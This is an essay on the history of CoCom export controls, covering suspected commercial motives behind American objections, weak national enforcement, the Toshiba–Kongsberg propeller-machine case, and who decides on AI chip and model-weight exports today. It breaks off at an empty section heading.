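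By 1990 the United States generally exempted products from reexport control if less than 25 per cent of their content was American. The German electrical manufacturers said this had reduced the problem but not removed it. Small and medium-sized firms found the regulations particularly difficult because they could not afford specialist compliance staff. The threshold also gave the manufacturer of a product just above it a reason to replace one or two American parts, even if the rest of the product still depended on American suppliers.

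## Did members use objections for commercial gain?

Some allied officials and exporters suspected that the United States objected to their sales to protect its own firms. In the 1970s the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member, raised nearly all the objections that led to refusals, and had the strongest computer industry. Computers also dominated the trade under exceptions, so an American objection to a French or Japanese sale would often have hurt a competitor of an American firm, and the critics concluded that this was intended.

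The facts were broadly right, but they show only that Washington had an opportunity to use objections for commercial gain. A government whose firms make the best computers can also consult the people who best understand the machines' military uses, and it may object more often for that reason. Its firms have the most to lose from strict rules.

### How to tell the motives apart

Suppose the American delegate reserved an opinion on the British computer for the Polish chemical works, and an American firm made a similar machine. Washington might have wanted the order for that firm, worried about military use, or not finished its review. Each explanation would produce a different pattern over many cases.

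| What to compare | Commercial motive | Security concern | Slow administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied sales that run into trouble | Those that compete with American firms | Those with the most military value | Those that need the most reviews |
| Similar sales by American firms | Washington approves them | Washington refuses them too | American firms wait just as long |
| What ends the objection | An American firm wins the order or catches up | The seller offers safeguards or a weaker machine | The departments finish their work |

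The comparison with American firms is the most useful but the hardest to make, because when Washington refused an American firm a licence, it did so before any request reached CoCom. A researcher would need the American licensing files as well as the committee's records. The best evidence would be internal papers, such as a letter in which a firm asked officials to stop a rival's sale. Motives can also be mixed, since an official who feared a machine's military use might still have been glad that a competitor lost the order.

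### What the allies and the Americans said in 1979

The Office of Technology Assessment's interviews in West Germany, France and Japan illustrate the suspicion well, but they do not show how common it was. The Office did not seek a representative sample, though it thought the answers were uniform enough to reflect widely shared opinions.

French officials made the most direct accusations. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, most of them thought that commercial rivalry strongly influenced CoCom's decisions. They complained that American companies could avoid US credit restrictions by exporting through European subsidiaries, while Washington could use reexport licences to delay French exports. Some also said that a government would object to another member's sale of an advanced product until its own firms could make it, and then drop the objection.

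That last complaint is hard to reconcile with the main charge against the United States. If governments objected to hold back whoever was ahead, the objector should usually have been a country that was behind, but the main charge depends on the United States being ahead. Someone who believed both could find a commercial motive for an American objection to almost any sale, whether American industry was ahead or behind.

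West German officials complained more about delay and unpredictability than about greed. They also believed that German companies had purely commercial reasons to watch for foreign competitors who evaded the rules, and did so. French officials thought that firms watched each other and had their own reasons not to sell the Soviet Union their latest technology. Commercial rivalry could therefore help the embargo as well as distort it, although the Office doubted that companies' self-interest always protected even their own industries.

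The interviews are weakest on Japan. The Office mostly predicted that, as Japan's computer makers caught up, Japanese officials might increasingly see American conduct in CoCom as an attempt to keep markets in the East. This forecast by American analysts is weak evidence of what Japanese officials believed in 1979.

The Office also noticed that Europeans had recently become more willing to blame American delays on complicated procedures. The auditors' evidence from 1977 supports this explanation, because American specialists reviewed requests alongside other duties and American exporters also faced delays.

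American executives in turn accused European and Japanese governments of interpreting military significance too narrowly, which let those countries' firms sell goods that American firms could not. As a result, they said, the communist buyer still got the technology and the American firm lost the sale. A common example was French semiconductor technology sold to Poland. The Office thought this technology had probably already helped Soviet manufacturers, and that American controls would have prevented the sale. American officials added that Europeans criticised Washington for mixing politics with trade while winning orders that American firms had to give up.

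Archival research gives this counter-charge some support. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a study of British government records, quotes a Board of Trade official who in 1955 wanted to end controls on radioactive isotopes, partly so that British makers of instruments containing isotopes could compete in every foreign market. But Britain had kept the controls for political reasons, so the commercial argument had not prevailed. Gong describes a plainer breach, in which the French bypassed CoCom in 1972 by selling China a missile-tracking instrument through a Swiss subsidiary.

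### The fear of giving away business secrets

An exception request contained information that competitors could use. To judge a sale, other governments needed to know what the product could do, who wanted it and why. A rival manufacturer who saw this information would learn of the customer, perhaps in time to make its own offer. Some critics told the Office of Technology Assessment that the procedure amounted to a forum for commercial espionage among Western countries.

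This fear applied mainly to the smaller members, which often relied on industry advisers. Belgian officials told a National Academies delegation in 1986 that they sometimes had to consult Belgian firms before taking a position. An adviser might have learned something useful from a request even without the proprietary details. The 1987 panel found that these consultations led others to suspect the governments of passing commercial intelligence to their own producers.

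American firms had influence at a different stage, when technical groups prepared American positions for list reviews. These groups drew on advisory committees of government and industry representatives, which gave firms a chance to comment on which goods CoCom should control, but not necessarily access to a foreign competitor's request.

One proposed remedy was to give CoCom a stronger technical staff, so that small governments could assess a request without asking a manufacturer. Another was to give defence ministries a larger role. Members had set up a group of military experts by the time the panel reported, but many Europeans feared that it would push for more controls. Replacing industry advisers with military ones would have reduced the risk of leaks but made objections more likely.

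### The Tass computer

The refusal of the Tass computer, which West German officials had cited as an example of American unpredictability, also led some Europeans to suspect a commercial motive. They thought Washington had held up the licence until foreign competitors gave up on the order, then approved it for an American firm.

The order of events makes it unlikely that the United States objected for commercial gain in this case. By early July 1978 the Soviet Union had reportedly chosen Sperry Univac over IBM and Burroughs to supply a message-switching network for its news agency, which foreign reporters would also use at the 1980 Moscow Olympics. Allen (1978) reported in *Sperry Univac Computers Might Carry News of Moscow Olympics*, a Minneapolis Star article, that the network might have been worth about $20 million. American officials had originally told computer firms that they would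 not approve any such advanced network because it could help the Soviet Union improve its military communications, and the Defense Department and the CIA were still worried about this.

Time's *Is trade a good weapon?* reported that President Carter cancelled the sale, worth only $6.8 million, later that month in response to the Soviet Union's sentencing of dissidents. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had pressed for a strong response. The Commerce Secretary, Juanita Kreps, opposed using trade in this way and had support from the State Department and the Treasury. One senior official doubted that the Soviet Union would free dissidents over a computer it could buy from France.

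The official was right about France, which got the contract even though Carter reversed his decision in April 1979. Sperry already had the order when Washington intervened, so approving the licence would have been the simplest way to help American industry. Refusing it gave a French competitor an opportunity. French officials still criticised the decision, which suggests that they minded the unpredictability of American policy even when they gained from it.

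The reversal is harder to interpret. Washington may have wanted to win the sale back from the French, in which case commercial interest led it to relax a control. But the refusal was a foreign policy decision, which none of the three explanations in the table covers. It also applied to an American firm, and CoCom played no part in it.

Washington had also turned down an American firm the year before, this time for military reasons. Control Data wanted to sell the Soviet Union a $13 million Cyber 76 computer for weather research in Moscow. Time reported that Defense Department scientists became alarmed because the Pentagon and the National Security Agency used an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to decipher codes and track Russian submarines. Carter had at first favoured the sale but changed his mind. Together with the refusal of the Burroughs computer for China in 1975, this case shows that American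 officials were willing to block valuable orders for American firms. The two cases do not rule out leniency towards American firms in less prominent ones.

### The reactor at Kaliningrad

In 1973 West Germany and the Soviet Union settled the economic terms for a nuclear power plant at Kaliningrad. The German company Kraftwerkunion would build it for $600 million, and the Soviet Union would supply West Germany with electricity from it. The United States and Britain objected in CoCom in January 1975. They argued that the Soviet Union had never agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites, and the United States also raised security concerns about selling it nuclear technology. West Germany replied that the Soviet Union already had nuclear power technology.

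West Germany abandoned the project in March 1976, officially because the two countries could not agree on supplying electricity from the plant to West Berlin. Many suspected that American objections were the real cause. West Germany bought enriched uranium from the United States and had feared that Washington would cut off supplies to stop the deal. Some also suspected that Washington had acted for the American manufacturer Westinghouse, which had beaten Kraftwerkunion to reactor sales in Spain and Yugoslavia. Westinghouse was reportedly interested in the Soviet project too.

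The commercial explanation is right only if American objections ended the project and Washington raised them to help Westinghouse. Neither has been established. German officials and business people disagreed about whether CoCom had finally approved the sale. Britain's objection also needs explaining, since Britain had no obvious reason to help Westinghouse.

The expected benefit to Westinghouse was also doubtful. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a CoCom refusal would have made it harder for Westinghouse to sell the Soviet Union a reactor later. The company could still have gained if Kraftwerkunion lost a large order and the experience that came with it. But a demand for inspections would have applied equally to American and German reactors, so it was a poor way to win the contract. A commercial motive would be more plausible if Washington had later supported a Westinghouse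 sale without inspections.

### Japan and two computer sales in 1978

Japan's objection to the sale of an IBM 370/138 to a factory in Shenyang is a useful test because the United States had made the request. According to Gong, who used Japanese diplomatic records, Japan complained that the request should have come from Tokyo because IBM Japan had assembled the machine.

Japan had a commercial reason to stop this sale. Fujitsu and Hitachi were challenging IBM with their own large computers, and Japan had been competing for the Chinese market for years. But once the United States withdrew its request, the Japanese government submitted one for the same computer. IBM kept the order, and Japan's computer makers gained nothing from it.

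Japan probably wanted to establish its authority over goods made on its territory. That authority had commercial value, because a country that controls the application has more say in the timing and terms of the export. The objection therefore served a national interest other than security, though it did not take a sale from a competitor. IBM did not ship the machine to China until March 1980 in any case, because of administrative delays.

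In November 1978 Japan reluctantly approved West Germany's request to sell Siemens 7.760-K computers to Chinese universities because it lacked a compelling reason to oppose it. Japan had as much commercial reason to block this sale as it had to block IBM's, and its veto alone would have been enough. Japanese officials apparently thought an objection needed a justification, even though the rules did not require one. It is unclear whether their reluctance was commercial, since Japan also pressed for careful safeguards on exports to China when members discussed them in 1980.

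The two cases suggest that a government with a rival industry did not automatically use its veto to help that industry. They are less informative about the United States, which objected far more often and could explain almost any objection to a computer sale by pointing to military uses.

### The 1987 panel's finding

The National Academies panel looked for evidence, especially during its visits to Europe and Asia, that the United States had used the exceptions process for unfair commercial advantage, and found none. It agreed that suspicion of commercial motives was widespread. The panel also disagreed with some American policy, and wanted Washington to stop requiring reexport licences for trade within CoCom.

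National Academies delegations visited six European countries in early 1986 and, according to the Academies' account, found that many Europeans believed American controls were partly a "smokescreen" for American commercial interests. The most common example was the recent easing of American policy on exports to China. Many thought Washington had deliberately not consulted its allies, to give American companies a head start. Officials at the European Space Agency suspected that some controls in fast-moving fields such as supercomputers protected markets more than security.

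When the delegations asked for proof, they received only vague anecdotes that did not connect an American decision to a commercial purpose. Most of the Europeans were also puzzled to hear that American industry thought the controls hurt it more than they hurt European industry.

This weakens the charge, but less than it seems. European exporters could know that they had lost a sale, and perhaps that an American firm had won it, but not what American officials had said to each other while the request was waiting. Most evidence of motive would be in American files, so the panel was asking people for proof they were unlikely to have.

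All the conversations were off the record, but US embassy officers sat in on some of the meetings with governments, and foreign officials may have been more careful in front of them. That cannot explain the lack of proof from the many people who made the accusation anyway, or from industry, whose meetings embassy officers generally did not attend. The finding also covered only exceptions, not whether the United States used list reviews or reexport licences for commercial ends.

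### Later interviews and archival research

A second set of interviews provides a partial check. Wolfgang Reinicke, of the Brookings Institution and Yale, studied West German views for a later National Academies panel. He completed the study in May 1990 (Reinicke 1991, *Recent Developments in Eastern Bloc Countries and Their Effects on CoCom*), when West German officials were demanding reform and had little reason to flatter Washington. Yet most respondents saw no sign that the United States had systematically used CoCom for its own economic interests. The study's chapter on these disputes, the National Academies' *The United States and the Federal Republic of Germany*, reports that many in the private sector thought the lists had hurt American industry as much as European firms.

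They made exceptions for machine tools and China. One argument was that the embargo on machine tools was especially strict because American manufacturers could not compete with German ones. West Germany had 45 per cent of the East European market and the United States had 2 per cent, so a strict control cost American firms very little. Washington need not have wanted to hurt German firms, since officials may have heard fewer complaints at home about controls on goods that American firms hardly sold in Eastern Europe.

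West German officials noticed that Washington was flexible on China, a market where American firms were strong. Trade between the United States and China grew from less than $1 billion in 1980 to $14 billion in 1988. But there is also documentary evidence for a strategic motive. Gong shows that American officials decided to favour China in 1979 as they became more worried about Soviet military power. By August that year, Belgium had also informally suggested that CoCom treat China more favourably.

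Some West Germans also cited airliner sales. The United States delayed sales of the European Airbus to East Germany and the Soviet Union, and approved them in 1988 only after the American manufacturer Boeing had won similar contracts with Poland and Romania. A commercial motive would produce this pattern, and the case is a better example for the critics than Tass or Kaliningrad. But relations with the East were also improving by 1988, and once Washington was ready to approve Boeing's sales, it could hardly refuse similar ones by Airbus. Dates alone cannot show whether Airbus had been waiting for Boeing or both had been waiting for a change in policy.

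American documents provide firmer evidence that commercial interests influenced which controls Washington wanted to relax. In April 1969 the State Department argued that reducing American restrictions on China to CoCom's level would help American companies compete with European and Japanese ones there. It also wanted to remove a source of irritation with allies. In 1972 the department favoured abolishing the special CoCom controls on China, partly because they hurt American firms more than foreign ones. President Nixon agreed, and the next year he set up a task force to look for ways to sell computers to China and study the risks.

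These papers show officials openly considering the interests of American exporters, but they do not show anyone blocking an allied sale to win the order for an American firm. Abolishing the special controls on China also freed allied firms to sell the same goods, so the United States gained by opening the market to all sellers in areas where it expected to do well.

In their 2022 book on American export controls, the historians Mario Daniels and John Krige argue, according to *Swimming with the coelacanth*, that the postwar system protected the American technological lead against allies as well as communist states. Bunk's *Cold Controls*, a review of the book, says that market share in high-technology goods became a priority in the 1980s as competition in semiconductors grew. If Daniels and Krige are right, commercial and security aims were hard to separate, because officials treated a strong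 American industry as part of national security. But their argument is about the purpose of American controls as a whole and does not establish why the United States objected to particular requests in Paris.

Using British and American archives, Frank Cain finds in *Computers and the Cold War* that the United States let Britain export its slower computers to the East to keep Britain engaged in CoCom, while strictly controlling faster ones. Restricting computers by speed fits a concern about military use, and the concession suggests that Washington sometimes put the committee's survival ahead of any wish to keep British competitors out. The concession could also have done little harm to American sales if the slower machines did not compete with the best American ones.

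The archival evidence so far is much stronger that commercial interests influenced the relaxation of controls than that members objected to allies' requests for commercial gain. Files on individual objections could still change that judgement, especially for machine tools and aircraft.

### Why unfounded suspicion still mattered

Suppose the United States objected to ten allied sales, nine because of a real military risk and one to help an American firm. If it explained all ten in the same general terms, the allies could not tell which objection was dishonest. Each exporter that lost a sale would have some reason to think its own sale was the one blocked for commercial reasons, and the nine honest objections would lose credibility too.

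CoCom's procedures made such doubts hard to settle. The American delegation sometimes could not explain why a decision was taking so long. Members also had no convenient file of past decisions, so a government could not easily check whether the United States had allowed an American firm to sell a similar machine to a similar buyer. Exporters knew even less, and many of those who met the 1987 panel wanted CoCom to release edited details of its decisions.

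People interpreted the large number of American exception requests according to what they already believed. The panel found that foreigners often took it as evidence that American firms were trying to enter the market first. People in the United States took it as evidence that Americans obeyed the rules more strictly than anyone else.

Many Europeans believed that Washington had organised the 1962 pipe embargo because American oil companies feared cheap Soviet oil in Western Europe. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this belief might be completely unfounded, but found that in 1979 the episode still shaped European opinions of export controls.

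By 1990 mistrust was affecting negotiations over which controls to remove. When the United States agreed that January to allow sales of some machine tools, a West German diplomat complained that German industry no longer made such old-fashioned machines. One official told Reinicke that West Germany would no longer accept relaxing controls in one industry alone and would insist on packages that gave German firms equal benefits. Members had already arranged for their working groups on computers, telecommunications and machine tools to report at the same time. This helped protect against a deal that favoured one country's exporters, but a disagreement over machine tools could then delay the release of computers that nobody still wanted to control.

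## Enforcement by each member state

CoCom left enforcement entirely to its members. If it had refused the British request to sell a computer to the Polish chemical works and the firm had shipped the machine anyway, only British customs officers, police and courts could have acted. American executives who complained that French or Japanese firms could sell goods that American firms could not were partly complaining about enforcement.

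Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989) puts CoCom's permanent staff at about a dozen and its annual budget at roughly $500,000. The committee could not inspect factories, fine firms or expel member governments. Members compared their national enforcement procedures in a subcommittee, but the subcommittee had no power to change them.

### Different laws for the same decision

*The East-West Trade Policies of America's CoCom Allies*, another chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1979 study, describes the different ways four governments turned CoCom's decisions into law. West Germany's 1961 foreign trade law left exports free unless the government had a specific reason to restrict them. Officials had to grant a licence unless they could show a real danger to national security, and a firm that disagreed could sue. Japan's 1949 law also presumed that exports were free and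 did not mention military grounds for control. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) listed strategic goods in separate orders. The Office found no French law that set out the licensing rules, and firms in France dealt only with customs officials. British officials handled about 1,000 applications a year and sometimes refused a licence for a sale that CoCom had approved.

The gaps were wider for know-how than for goods. GAO reported in 1979 that at least two members had no law to control technology. Their governments could agree in Paris to withhold blueprints but could not legally stop a firm from sending them.

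### Four ways a control could fail

A controlled item could reach a proscribed destination because the exporter's government read the definition loosely or had too few people to check, because the firm lied, or because someone in a third country passed the goods on. Several of these failures could occur in one case, but each needed a different remedy.

| Failure | Did the exporter's government know? | What might have helped |
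|---|---|---|
| Loose reading of a definition | Yes | Clearer definitions, or agreement on why the item mattered |
| Too few staff | Often not | More officials and inspectors |
| Deception by the firm | No | Checks on the goods themselves, heavier penalties |
| Diversion through a third country | Usually not | Checks abroad, help from neutral governments |

The sale of French semiconductor technology to Poland, which American executives often cited, may have resulted from a loose interpretation of CoCom's rules. It is not clear that France broke a rule, since French officials could have approved in good faith a sale that American officials would have refused. Some observers told the Office of Technology Assessment that they suspected the French government of ignoring breaches of its licensing procedure, particularly where Soviet buyers had made promises about end use.

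A loose reading in one country could cost a firm in another its sale. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington refused because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry, then relented because similar ones were available from France. According to Wrubel, French exporters had sold such presses without going to CoCom, but France never admitted it, and CoCom therefore refused the American request. (The counts of requests for 1974–77 show no American refusals, so CoCom may have decided the case later or recorded it differently.)

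Japan's MITI made a similar choice when the shipbuilder Ishikawajima-Harima sold the Soviet Union a floating dock for $48.6 million. The dock could lift 80,000 tons and was the largest of its kind in the country. Japan's Defence Agency warned that it could have military uses, but MITI let the licence stand. Wrubel treats the sale as a breach of CoCom's restrictions, but members added certain dry docks to the list only in the 1980s, so the earlier list may not have clearly covered this one.

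Staff shortages are easier to document. In 1987 Norway had six officials overseeing export licences and Japan had 34 inspectors for CoCom's rules, while the American Commerce Department had 488 people in its licensing office alone. The United States also had more exports to license, but six people could not have looked closely at many applications.

Members did even less to check one another. Each government was supposed to send CoCom a monthly report on its administrative exceptions. GAO found that only the major participants had filed any reports since 1972, and that these were on average 18 months late, and as much as 30 months late in one case. A government could therefore wrongly license an advanced machine as an administrative exception, and the mistake could go unnoticed until long after delivery. American officials only skimmed the reports, and GAO found no evidence that they had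 used them to question another government.

American enforcement at home was also patchy. In the late 1970s the Commerce Department had one full-time investigator checking buyers before it issued licences. Its inspectors did 88 per cent of their cargo checks in New York, although the area's ports probably handled no more than 55 per cent of controlled shipments. The inspectors rarely worked at night or on weekends.

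From April 1976, firms that sold certain computers to communist countries had to visit the buyers regularly and report on how they were using the machines. When GAO asked for the reports on three such sales, it found that one supplier had sent none, another was behind, and the third should have been reporting to a different government. Members did not share these reports, so none could tell how well the others were running the scheme.

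Firms could also deceive governments that tried to enforce the rules. In 1986 the Japanese company Shinsei Trading sent computer memory worth 17.6 million yen to China in packages labelled as the personal belongings of staff on business trips. The case appears in the National Academies' *Punishment of Foreign Exchange Law COCOM-related Export Violations*, a list dated March 1990.

Diversion through a third country was especially hard to prevent, because the exporter's government had little authority over goods once they were abroad. To keep some control, that government could ask for an import certificate before licensing a sale to a Western buyer, and for proof of delivery afterward. In the certificate, the buyer's government usually pledged that the goods would not go on to a proscribed country. But in 1987 the National Academies panel found only a handful of countries outside CoCom from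 which all members requested these documents. The panel called the surveillance of exports to third countries the weakest link in the system.

West German officials admitted that technology might reach communist countries through Austria, Switzerland or Sweden, and that they could do little to prevent it. The missile-tracking instrument that Gong describes reached China in 1972 through a Swiss subsidiary. If French officials knew about that sale, better paperwork would not have stopped it.

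The United States did little to follow up its own exports. Between April 1977 and January 1978 it started only five checks on goods already abroad. In one case the equipment was missing and had probably been diverted to a communist country. When the American delegate asked other members about suspected diversions, they did not always reply.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules began with Soviet spying. A ring led by John Walker, who had served in the US Navy, passed naval secrets to Moscow. The Soviet Union learned from these secrets that the Americans could track its submarines by the noise of their propellers. It then looked in the West for machine tools that could make quieter propellers.

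Early in 1980 the Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine made the MBP-110, a propeller-milling machine that cost $4 million to $5 million. Its nine independently controllable axes allowed it to cut the complicated curves of an advanced propeller blade. Kongsberg Trade, part of the Norwegian state arms company Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, agreed to supply the computers that guided the machines and the software for designing and making propellers.

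The parties signed five contracts in 1981, covering four machines, their controllers, five years of service and spare parts, and finder's fees for Wako Koeki. Toshiba Machine exported through its usual broker, C. Itoh, and later admitted doing so to avoid making licensing officials suspicious.

On 19 May 1981 Toshiba Machine applied to MITI for permission to export a different model, the TDP 70/110. It described this as a two-axis machine, which CoCom's rules allowed, and said the buyer was an electric power utility in Leningrad. Toshiba's sales brochures did not include the model. No inspector at MITI questioned the application, and nobody noticed that the machines leaving Japan did not match the licence. Kongsberg gave the Norwegian authorities similar false papers. At least some of the equipment went to a naval shipyard on the Baltic near Leningrad.

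The companies did not route the goods through a third country or hide their dealings with the buyer. Over eighteen months, Japanese and Norwegian engineers travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install the machines, and Soviet engineers went to Japan four times to inspect them. In 1984 Toshiba sold the Soviet Union four more propeller-milling machines, this time with five axes.

MITI may have been partly responsible as well as a victim. Wrubel cites Japanese press reports of a memo in which a ministry official explained CoCom's procedures to Toshiba and suggested ways round them. If the reports were accurate, more inspectors alone would not have prevented the failure, because officials had helped the firm.

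Western intelligence agencies apparently missed the sale until 1985. Japanese officials said the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office demanded money for his silence that December and wrote to CoCom when he did not get it. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from a series of clues. *Hard Then, Harder Now* dates the discovery to 1987, when it says American analysts noticed advanced propellers on Soviet submarines. Wrubel's earlier date is more convincing because it comes with a detailed account of the informant, and the public learned of the sale from a Detroit newspaper on 27 April 1987. No licensing or customs check uncovered the sale in any of these accounts.

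### How much the machines helped Soviet submarines

One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years. The official said the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare over the next fifteen to twenty years to compensate. Another estimate put the cost of modifying American detection equipment at more than $10 billion, at least 500 times the price of the four machines. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO could hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away before the sale and from only 10 miles afterwards.

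Japanese officials disputed the American assessment. They had an interest in a low figure, as the Pentagon had in a high one, but there were other reasons for doubt. The Soviet Union was also improving its submarines by itself, and Wrubel counts among these advances three new classes that were a hundred times quieter than older Soviet boats. American officials first thought that the Soviet Union had used the nine-axis machines for submarine propellers, but later decided that it had used the five-axis machines from 1984 for submarines and the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers. If so, the original sale did not cause the damage that they had first blamed on it.

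The machines probably helped, since the Soviet Union went to considerable trouble to get them and bought software made for the purpose. The figure of seven to ten years is much less certain, because it depends on a guess about how quickly Soviet engineers would have made quieter propellers without Western machines.

### Punishment in Japan, Norway and the United States

The Japanese government barred Toshiba Machine from trading with fourteen Soviet-bloc countries for a year from 22 May 1987. It also barred C. Itoh from exporting machine tools to the bloc for three months and sent Wako Koeki a letter of reprimand. The chairman and president of Toshiba Machine's parent company resigned, as did the president and three other executives of Toshiba Machine. Police arrested two Toshiba Machine employees. In March 1988 a Tokyo court gave two former executives suspended prison sentences and fined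 Toshiba Machine 2 million yen (about $16,000), roughly a thousandth of the price of the four machines.

Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, including its Moscow office, and ended all support for equipment already delivered. It barred those who had taken part in the sales from working for Kongsberg again and charged the trading company's manager with giving false information to the licensing authorities. It also began reviewing every export licence Kongsberg had received since 1970.

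Congress wanted to punish the companies as well. American export law did not cover the sale because the machines contained no American parts or technology, so they needed no reexport licence. Members of the House smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. In June 1987 the Senate voted 78 to 19 against permanently banning both companies from selling in the United States. It instead chose an amendment by Senator Jake Garn that would have banned imports from both corporate groups for two to five years.

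The Reagan administration opposed the amendment. It feared that other countries would retaliate and that members would be less willing to take part in CoCom if the United States alone punished them. IBM, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard and other large American companies also lobbied against it because they depended on Toshiba for components and finished products. Apple, for example, bought a printer that only Toshiba made.

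The final version, in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of August 1988, was narrower. It banned imports only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, for three years, while the parent companies lost US government contracts for the same period. Under the U.S. Code, sanctions for a serious violation after 23 August 1988 would extend to the offender's parent company and affiliates.

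Wrubel objected to punishing parent companies because there was no evidence that Toshiba Corporation had known about the sale, and American law does not generally hold an unknowing parent responsible for its subsidiary. But the threat of losing American business gives a parent a strong reason to supervise its subsidiaries, which a fine of $16,000 does not. Wrubel also objected, more convincingly, that such sanctions work only against firms that sell a lot in the United States, so they cannot replace enforcement by the exporter's own government.

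### Did unanimity weaken enforcement?

The National Academies panel wanted to end the unanimity rule for removals partly because it expected members to be lax about controls they no longer believed in. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that control lists grow over time, and that this growth weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect.

If the panel was right, breaches should have been most common for items that most members wanted to drop. Nobody has the figures to test this, but it is consistent with the growth of exceptions for China in 1956 and with the overdue reports on administrative exceptions, which concerned the least sensitive goods. The United States proposed ending the reporting requirement if members kept control of the underlying technology, but CoCom did not agree, so the requirement stayed in force even though members were largely ignoring it.

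The Toshiba case does not fit the panel's argument. Wrubel describes the sale as one that all members agreed they had to prevent, so disbelief in the control cannot explain it. A shorter list would not have helped either, because Toshiba Machine got its licence by describing a machine that CoCom already allowed. The American record also fits the argument poorly, since the United States believed in the embargo at least as strongly as any other government but did not keep track of its own computer safeguards.

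Small budgets explain much of this, and weak penalties probably contributed. In 1979 the maximum prison sentence in Japan for breaking export controls was three years, and the Office of Technology Assessment put the minimum fine at 300,000 yen, then about $1,500. Norway had only two years to prosecute a breach, and the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale stayed secret for longer than that. American penalties could also be light. GAO cites a man who was fined $2,500 and given three years' probation for conspiring to export strategic equipment to a proscribed country.

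Governments also had commercial reasons not to scrutinize exports too closely. About a third of West Germany's machine-tool exports went to communist countries, and French officials said Soviet orders had revived their medium-sized machine-tool makers. In Japan, MITI both promoted industry and had sole charge of export licensing.

Unanimity therefore probably did some harm, mostly at the lower end of the list, where governments had the least reason to care about the controls. It may also have hurt enforcement indirectly, because outdated items that stayed on the list took up time that officials could have spent examining machines like Toshiba's. But thin staffing, weak penalties and the value of the order better explain the most damaging breach.

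### What improved in the 1980s

Reform began before the Toshiba case became public. After ministers called in 1982 for controls of "equal effectiveness", members tightened some licensing and enforcement procedures and began asking neutral countries to cooperate. In 1985 they began to address the diversion of goods in transit. The National Academies panel concluded in 1987 that the United States could rely on CoCom with much more confidence than a few years earlier. The Toshiba revelations that year cast doubt on this conclusion. The original contracts dated from before the reforms, but Toshiba sold the five-axis machines in 1984, after the ministers' call.

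Japan and Norway then went further. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence to five years and the longest export ban from one year to three. It planned to increase its CoCom inspectors from 34 to 80, gave the Foreign Ministry a role in enforcement, and set up a council to review exports of advanced computers, machine tools and semiconductor equipment to the Soviet bloc. Norway proposed extending the time limit for prosecutions to ten years and applying its controls to services and technology. It also planned to warn customs officers of coming exports so they could check the shipments, which might have exposed the false papers in 1981. It planned to increase its licensing staff by half, which meant adding about three people.

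Japan also punished smaller offences. In 1988 a court fined Shinsei Trading and its managing director 200,000 yen each for the memory sent to China. These fines were lower than the minimum that the Office had reported in 1979. The government also barred the company from exporting anything for a month, which probably cost it more than the fine.

Outside pressure explains the timing of these changes. By the Japanese account, CoCom had received the letter about the sale around the end of 1985, but Japan did not impose its export ban until May 1987, 25 days after the newspaper story. By then both companies had a lot of American business at risk. Toshiba sold between $2 billion and $4 billion of goods a year in the United States, and one House bill would have stopped the Pentagon from buying the Penguin missiles that Kongsberg was developing for the US Navy.

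American pressure made allied governments spend money and offend exporters sooner than they otherwise would have, but it worked best for controls that they already thought worth having. Pressure alone had not been enough in the Siberian pipeline dispute of 1982, whereas in 1987 Japan and Norway already accepted the control that their firms had broken. Norway also had its own reasons to worry about quieter submarines, because the Soviet Northern Fleet operated off its coast. The National Academies panel had credited the earlier reforms to a similar consensus, since no ally seriously disputed that Soviet purchases of advanced Western technology were a military threat.

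## Who decides on AI chip and model exports today

No committee like CoCom votes on exports of AI models, AI chips or the machines that make the chips. When CoCom dissolved in 1994, its members lost their veto over one another's sales, and governments have since licensed exports under their own laws. The United States can still stop some foreign sales, because it applies its export rules to certain goods made abroad. The table shows who decided in early December 2026.

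| | AI chips | Chipmaking machines | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the list | The United States, for the most advanced chips | Each exporting country, partly from a shared list | The United States had an entry from January 2025 to November 2026 but never enforced it |
| Who grants licences | The US Commerce Department, even for chips made in Taiwan | The exporting country | The Commerce Department, if it tells a developer to apply |
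| Who can block another country's sale | The United States | The United States, though it exempts most Dutch and Japanese machines | Nobody, if a foreign developer releases its own model |
| Who enforces | American agencies, with help from countries the chips pass through | The exporting country | American agencies, through the developer |

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

In 1996 the former CoCom members and several other states set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which keeps common lists of arms and dual-use items. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, writes that Wassenaar works more openly than CoCom did, has no target country and admits virtually any state that the existing members unanimously accept. Russia is a member, but China is not.

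Changes to the lists need consensus, so Russia can keep a new type of chip or machine off them, as any CoCom member could with CoCom's lists. But no member can block another's sale. Each government decides for itself whether to license a listed item, so the whole list is under what CoCom called national discretion. A member that approves much the same sale that another recently refused only has to tell the others afterwards. Following the lists is also voluntary. Casey writes that because consensus is hard to reach, some policymakers have come to favour coordinating in smaller groups of like-minded states.

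Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The machines were on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to send one to China. American officials had no vote on that licence, but they pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale, and the government let the licence lapse in 2019. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

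### Controls since October 2022

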